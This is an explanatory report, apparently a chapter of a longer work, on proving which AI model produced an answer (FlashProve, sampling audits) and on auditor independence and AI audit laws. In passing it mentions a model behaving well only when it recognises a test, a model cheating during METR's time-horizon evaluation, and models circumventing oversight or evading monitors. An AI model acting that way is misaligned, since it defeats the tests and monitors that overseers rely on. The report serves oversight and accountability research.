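On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for a language model's answers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL (a Swiss university), MIT and StarkWare, a cryptography company. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

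The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, or weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures.

| Item | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, which then covers roughly 16 million requests |
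| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Downloading a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra load on the developer | About 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The developer does almost all of the work. A hospital could check a proof on an ordinary computer without the weights or a graphics processor. A service with ten million requests a day would use up a commitment in about a day and a half. If the developer then publishes a new commitment, the auditor needs evidence that it is to the same weights as the old one.

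Cryptographic proofs of inference are rapidly getting faster. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* cited 2024 work in describing the best zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than running the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, looked for lighter proofs because existing systems require too much computation from the developer. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve runs at 110 tokens per second, so it needs about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

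That comparison comes from Anthropic, but outsiders can repeat its measurements because it released FlashProve's code under an open licence. Other systems are hard to rank. The company Attestable, unrelated to the *Attestable Audits* prototype, reports 53 tokens per second on one H100, but for a different model with much longer text. noze found that on 12 August no outsider could rerun Attestable's tests or review its method's security, because the company had not published enough. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a language model's entire calculation.

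### What a FlashProve proof covers

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits of FlashProve that Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens of text at a time and works only for mixture-of-experts models. In its current form, it could prove which model answered a short question, but not which model carried out a long task inside a company.

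The proof also applies to a whole-number version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every position. An auditor who demanded exact matches would have rejected all 192, even from an honest provider.

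One solution is for the developer to serve the whole-number version. The audit must then test that version too, because a score from the floating-point model would describe a slightly different system. Another solution is to accept tokens that the model did not rank first. Ticong notes that FlashProve has such a scoring policy, but that it gives a narrower assurance. The policy is more likely to miss a substitute model, or a few words altered on the way to the user.

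FlashProve hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture. To use FlashProve on its own models, Anthropic would have to disclose their architecture, which it generally withholds even from METR's embedded team, or extend the system to hide it. According to Infobae, the time a proof takes to generate could also leak information about the weights, a risk the prototype doesn't address.

Auditors also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. The team used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, to show that FlashProve's protocol is secure. It wrote a slow checker in Lean and another in C++ for daily use, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

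No part of the program that makes the proofs has been formally verified. This is a greater risk to the developer than to the auditor, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whatever program produced it, but a faulty proof-making program could reveal the developer's secret weights.

Constantin quotes Anthropic calling FlashProve "intermediate progress". Ticong writes that the code is an unmaintained research prototype and that Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services. Anthropic suggests that evaluators could use it, among other things, to confirm that the model they test is the one being offered. It could also help auditors who use AI in their own work. For example, the Hugging Face investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts. If the transcripts had been short enough, a proof could have shown that the standard model read them, not a specially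 trained copy.

Some checks need less computation when the checker is allowed to have the weights. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a compact hash of the model's activations with its answer, and the checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the hash. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even when the two sides used different hardware. It would suit a company that rents computing power to run an open model. Customers of a closed model could use it only through someone the developer trusts with the weights.

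### Checking a sample of the answers

Proving every answer would multiply a developer's computing bill by 70 or more. A random sample is much cheaper. Suppose a provider sends 1 percent of requests to a different model, and an auditor demands proofs for 300 answers chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 300 came from the other model is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This is the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound for querying a model, but a valid proof shows that a single answer came from an exact set of weights, which statistical identity tests cannot do.

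For a service that answers ten million requests a day, proving 300 answers would add about 0.3 percent to the day's GPU time, even at 94 times the normal GPU time per answer. The auditor would download about 5.6 GB of proofs and could check them in about an hour and a half. Rarer substitutions take more checks to detect. If only 0.1 percent of answers come from another model, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one. Making 300 checks a day for ten days raises that chance to 95 percent.

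The provider must answer before it learns which answers the auditor will check, as in Aumann and Lindell's protocol. The auditor also needs a strict rule for missing proofs. If the provider can blame technical faults for up to three missing proofs in 300 checks and still pass, it can use those excuses for substituted answers. A provider that substitutes 1 percent of answers would then pass about 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if no missing proofs were excused.

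The other model may sometimes give the same answer the committed model would have given, especially when the answer is a single word. The provider can then produce a valid proof. If this happens for half of the substituted answers, the chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1 percent of its answers falls from 95 to about 78 percent. The customer is no worse off for those answers, because the committed model would have written the same words.

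A random sample of all traffic is unlikely to catch a model substitution that affects only a few people. If one government department receives a different model and sends one in 100,000 requests, 300 checks will almost certainly miss the substitution. The department would need to request proofs for its own traffic. Outsiders receive no answers from agents that work only inside the developer, so someone with access to internal records has to draw the sample. An embedded evaluator could do this if the developer's systems could produce proofs for long tasks.

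### A good test, complete records and a sound judgement

A proof that a model passed a test does not show that the test can detect dangerous behavior. If all 200 biology questions are in English and the model gives dangerous answers in another language, the proof will still be valid and the score correct. The same is true if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Customers could then check every answer against c and find no substitution, because the model would have the same weights in use as it had during the test.

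Commitments also cover only what the developer chooses to commit to. A company with twelve models can publish commitments to eleven, and every proof about the eleven will be valid. Commitments to OpenAI's public models, for example, would not have covered the research prototype that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

Closing this gap would require checking the computers as well as the models. Constantin mentions that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a provider's chips serve only approved models, but they would first need a complete list of the chips. Researchers are working on ways to obtain such evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, rerunning a company's calculations, and physical sensors. David (in Somerville) (2026) judged on 1 December,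 in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the tools for verifying a treaty on AI training were not ready to deploy, though he writes that he is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for his research. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens gives his judgment some independent support.

Someone also has to decide what a proven figure means. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. OpenAI could in principle have proved that all three were calculated correctly, but METR would still have had to decide whether any of them was a credible estimate.

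## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

Someone has to judge what the evidence means, no matter how much an auditor sees or a developer proves, and readers usually cannot repeat that judgement. Even an auditor with full access can therefore mislead readers without lying, by softening a conclusion, agreeing to leave out an awkward question, or misunderstanding the records. NPR reported in September 2026 that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest with AI companies.

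### How a well-informed auditor can go wrong

Payment is the most familiar pressure on auditors. A company that buys its own audit can switch auditors the next year, so an auditor may profit from a reputation for leniency. Funding can also give a company access to the test problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and then used it to demonstrate its o3 model. One contractor complained that Epoch AI should have disclosed the funding, and some contributors reportedly did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems.

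A developer's choice of auditor can bias a report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors estimate the same risk, and their estimates follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer could tell in advance whose estimate would be lowest and hired that auditor, the published figure would on average be 11.6 points too low. Developers rarely know this much, but they can read an auditor's past reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers much discretion.

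Auditors who refuse payment from a company may still want it to invite them back. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the evaluators' position as "We are their subordinate and depend on access to their APIs". *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR has dealt with its dependence on funding but not on access. The hope of a job at the company can affect individual evaluators in the same way, even when their organization has no financial tie to it.

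An auditor's other business with a developer can matter more than the audit fee. In a hypothetical case, a consulting group might earn $1 million from an audit and $100 million a year from other work with the same developer. If a harsh report cost the group 1 percent of that other work, the loss would equal the audit fee.

A shared outlook is harder to detect because nobody has to apply pressure. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* describes how effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, made AI safety a priority and drew its supporters into AI companies. Some of them became wealthy, and their donations now support organizations that evaluate those companies. Evaluators and company staff who share a background may worry about the same dangers and overlook the same others. For example, they might examine the risk of an AI takeover thoroughly but give little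 attention to harm to ordinary users.

Finally, the auditor may lack the staff or skill for the job. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results have more sources of variation as an evaluation expands from a model to a system to several agents. An auditor who cannot think of a better explanation for a result may accept the company's, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the auditor lacked skill or was afraid to challenge the company.

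### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on how an auditor's incentives affect its reports comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid.

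This system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit. A proper audit would have cost much more at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

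The researchers divided 473 plants into two groups at random. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
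- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
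|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. The new rules reduced false reporting by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

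Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

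Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

### What carries over to AI

The finding that applies most directly to AI is that existing safeguards, such as certificates, a limit on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence, did not produce honest reports while plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the results. The same audit firms also reported differently under different rules, so an evaluator's good record under one contract is weak evidence about its work under another.

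Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take standard measurements. Few organizations can examine a frontier model, and their skills differ, so a random draw might send biologists to inspect training code. An outside body could instead draw at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular task, or choose at random which weeks of records an evaluator examines. Somebody would still need the power to make the developer admit the chosen auditor. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure, though about three in ten still submitted none.

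Central payment would help where developers now pay a fee, but not where an evaluator takes no fee and worries about losing access.

Repeat checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later. AI auditors could use them for test results and simple facts. A second team might rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same model weights, or recount a week's alerts. But no instrument can measure whether a judgment such as "the risk is low" is true.

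Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative from 2012 in which whoever hires the inspector randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In an AI audit, an outside body could have a few invented incidents planted in the records. An auditor who omits a fifth of all unwelcome findings would have an 89 percent chance of omitting at least one of ten planted incidents (1 − 0.8¹⁰). However, an auditor might miss an incident through lack of skill rather than a wish to please. The check would also fail if anyone tipped off the auditor, and the outside body would have to remove the invented incidents before publication.

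Someone also has to act on honest reports for them to have much effect. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. If no regulator, insurer or customer responded to an accurate but unfavourable audit of an AI developer, the developer would have less reason to change its practices.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum had already published a standard for independence, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the standard comes from organizations that must meet it.

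Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits the developer from exercising organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the AEF-1 checklist has specific questions about some of them. METR has published completed checklists with its reports.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too weak. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the Forum's twelve members and describes billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that create evaluator organizations, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. In his view, independence depends on how an arrangement looks to a reasonable outsider. He quotes METR's own test, which is whether publishing a conflict in full would leave a reasonable person with "materially less trust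 in the assessment". He doubts that readers would accept similar ties between oil companies and environmental evaluators.

People involved in the project responded by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with an invented case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organization with funding from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

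| Criticism | Relevant part of AEF-1 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs, finished consulting work and pending offers go unreported | The employment question covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor | Yes for the checklist. The general duty to disclose conflicts could cover all three, but the evaluator decides what counts |
| A rival developer could control the evaluator | Section 2.2 rules out control only by the developer under evaluation; evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding | Yes, though readers would at least learn about the shares |
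| Donors can hold stakes in AI companies that nobody discloses | Section 2.2 covers control by the developer, not donations from its shareholders | Largely. A large stake might fall under the general duty, if the evaluator knows of it and considers it relevant |
| The hope of future access can influence a current evaluation | Sections 2.2 and 2.4 cover control and disclosure, not the right to return | Yes, and disclosure alone could not solve the problem |

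Bak-Coleman also points out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. He links to the disclosures in METR's own report as evidence of the job discussions, so METR does not appear to have hidden them. He also names a former OpenAI employee who contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That person's recent employment is missing from the report's checklist.

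These examples show that readers cannot rely on the checklist alone, though they do not show that a conflict changed a finding. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers.

The argument about donors is less conclusive. Oil and tobacco companies stood to gain from research that played down harm, whereas many people who fund AI safety work fear a catastrophe. Donors might prefer a reassuring report if they own AI shares, or an alarming one if they want stricter regulation. Readers therefore need to know who the major donors are and what they own, but can't assume that donations make evaluators lenient.

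### METR, Faculty and Goodfire

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, but it also uses the companies' free access and tokens for its own research and engineering, NDTV reports. Losing a developer's cooperation could therefore disrupt that work as well as the next evaluation. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR's team had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence of its independence than the company's assurance.

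Donations create a different kind of dependence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and estimates that this could amount to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients. If part of that money reached METR through a charity, METR could still truthfully say that Anthropic did not pay it, but readers would have reason to discount the statement. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing donations from people with large stakes in the companies it assesses, including donations made through intermediaries.

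Faculty's position is more awkward because its parent company, Accenture, has other business with Anthropic. Whether Faculty meets the independence condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter depends on the size of that business and on whether a parent company's business counts. It should count, because a parent can influence its subsidiary's budget and its managers' careers. However, a large consulting group can hire more staff than a small nonprofit and does not depend on a few donors. Faculty could reduce this conflict of interest by disclosing how much Accenture earns from Anthropic and by keeping the people who sell to Anthropic away from the evaluation.

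Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, according to Bak-Coleman. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares, one of OpenAI's main rivals has a financial interest in a company with deep access to OpenAI's models. The contract gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI, while the investment could raise the suspicion that Goodfire is biased against it. Each pressure may affect different findings, so the two do not cancel out.

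### Licences and an overseer for auditors

One proposed remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body checks evaluators before they may do certain work. The European Commission has begun to consider what such a check should cover. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence of people who evaluate models that pose systemic risks.

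A licence would help a hospital or insurer that cannot judge an evaluator's skill. But an accrediting body needs technical standards to test evaluators against, and none have been agreed. An early scheme might mostly reward good paperwork and exclude small specialist groups. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A weak report from a licensed auditor might do this, since the company could cite the licence when anyone questioned the report.

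An overseer would also check auditors' work after they had begun. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues describe the board as a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, conducts investigations and sets fines.

A similar body for AI could read the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers, repeat some of the tests and arrange the planted incidents. It could then tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusions, which would have helped readers of METR's November assessment. If it reviewed many audits, it might also notice that one evaluator was consistently more lenient with companies that invited it back.

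The accounting reform went less far than the Gujarat experiment, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

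Copying the accounting board's powers would also leave the main problem in AI unsolved, because fining or suspending auditors does not stop a developer from refusing to invite a critic back. An AI overseer would need the power to assign auditors, or at least to guarantee that they could return after an unfavourable report. It would also need skilled staff, many of whom would probably come from AI companies and evaluators. These recruits could share the outlook that the overseer was meant to correct, so it would also need some staff from other fields, such as accounting and accident investigation.

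Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, because donations are unpredictable and too small. Pooling would weaken the link between one company's payment and any one report. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The Forum is made up of AI developers, so if it also chose the auditors, the industry would keep the power that the Gujarat experiment took away from the plants. Someone outside the industry should choose the auditors, even if companies supply the money.

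## What the law lets auditors demand

A developer that voluntarily invites an auditor decides how much to show and whether to repeat the invitation. A law can take some of those decisions away. By December 2026, the European Union had the power to examine AI models, Illinois had passed a law requiring audits, and California had passed rules for auditors. These laws differ in who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens if a developer refuses.

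### Audits of large online platforms

Since 2023, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit examines whether they meet their obligations under the act, which include assessing and reducing the risks their services create.

The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral or written questions. It may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain any part of the audit it could not complete. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving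 it. The platform may remove confidential information from the public copy, but regulators get the complete report and the reasons for each removal. A platform that breaches the act can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. Article 37 is meant to limit the pressure this puts on auditors. A firm cannot audit matters related to other services it provided to the platform in the previous 12 months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's old system had a stricter time limit of three years, and auditors there still reported false readings.

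### When the European Commission evaluates a model

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself. The office can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate risks on a scale that concerns the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

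The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for, among other things, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. Source code would normally reveal a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR's embedded team. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object that answering a narrow question does not require the weights.

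The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This would help keep test questions secret. The evaluators would still have to verify that the logging was off or take the developer's word for it.

Developers have little influence over who audits them. The European Commission selects experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. It considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. Experts therefore don't need the goodwill of a developer they criticize to get their next assignment, though they may want the Commission's goodwill.

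A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects.

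This power is better suited to questions about a model than about a company. To find out how staff responded to an alarm, the AI Office would mainly use Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls Article 91 the foundation of the enforcement system and notes that developers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Neither provision mentions a right to interview staff or enter premises, although the implementing regulation lists "internal access", which it does not define, among the things the Commission may request.

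The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model used only internally, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face incident, might therefore fall outside Article 92. Neither the article nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish its experts' findings, so a hospital or insurer might learn nothing from an evaluation.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU code

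The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the more routine case of developers arranging their own outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They need not do so if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that relies on a failed search must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

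The code calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues found, does not explain what this means in practice. They proposed three access levels to fill the gap. Under the code, one company could offer a few weeks of queries to a helpful-only model, another could offer activations and fine-tuning, and both could call the access appropriate. An evaluator who wanted more would have no agreed specification to cite. The Commission's detailed list does not solve this problem because it applies only to evaluations under Article 92.

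The AI Office can act against a signatory that fails to meet the underlying duties in the AI Act. The evaluator cannot enforce the code. If the developer refuses a request, the evaluator can only accept the limits, report them or decline the work.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later.

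Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires certain developers to hire an auditor every year. It covers those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor would be disqualified if its parent company had other contracts with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

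The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to compare documents or have a colleague check a conclusion.

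The audit tests compliance with the act's main section, which requires a developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. Because the developer sets its own thresholds in the framework, it could pass this part of the audit by following weak rules.

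The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management. Suppose a developer announces, "Our internal agents cannot cause serious harm unnoticed", using "serious harm" to mean a catastrophe. An auditor checking compliance would have grounds to ask for the alert records and the results of any attempts to evade the monitors. The developer would have a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, so the auditor might also need to find out what the developer knew when it made the claim.

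The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the company's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

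The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report. This is a significant weakness compared with the Digital Services Act, which gives regulators the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, but the audit provision gives no other outsider a right to read it.

The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor as a recipient. An employee who told the auditor about a missing log would have to look for protection in another law or also report the problem to the attorney general.

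### How much a fine deters

A developer that does not get the required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act has no separate penalty for withholding a particular document, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without that document did not meet the legal requirements.

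Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $50 million by keeping an auditor out. If only the fine mattered, it would still gain $49 million in Illinois after paying the maximum penalty for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would cost it $600 million.

Concealment is harder to detect than an open refusal. Under the earlier rule, a penalty deters concealment only if the chance of discovery exceeds G/(G + L). For concealment worth $50 million, that chance must be above 98 percent if the penalty is $1 million, but only above about 8 percent if it is $600 million. These figures assume that the authorities impose the maximum fine, and they exclude the loss of customers and reputation, which could easily cost more than an Illinois fine.

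### California and New York

California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors.

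The law gives these organizations no right to see anything. A developer may still want to hire one because an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's system. This could encourage careful audits, but it also gives a company a reason to look for an auditor likely to approve. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

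The companion law regulates the auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors must give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They cannot seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, which would rule out job discussions like those one evaluator had during METR's November assessment of Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

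SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls needed to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to registration, a group that only tests what a model can do may not need to register.

New York's RAISE Act gives outside auditors less than Illinois's law does. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must establish and publish safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that neither this act nor California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, requires the annual independent audits that Illinois does. An auditor can use the published protocols as criteria but has no right to the records that would show whether a company follows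 them.

### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from Obernolte's office that coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development.

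The sponsors' broader discussion draft from June was more demanding than the Illinois law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have restricted state regulation for three years. If Congress enacted such a restriction without an equally strong audit duty, developers could face less scrutiny than Illinois plans. Illinois allows a federal regime to replace its own only if the federal regime includes substantially equivalent independent audits.

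The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

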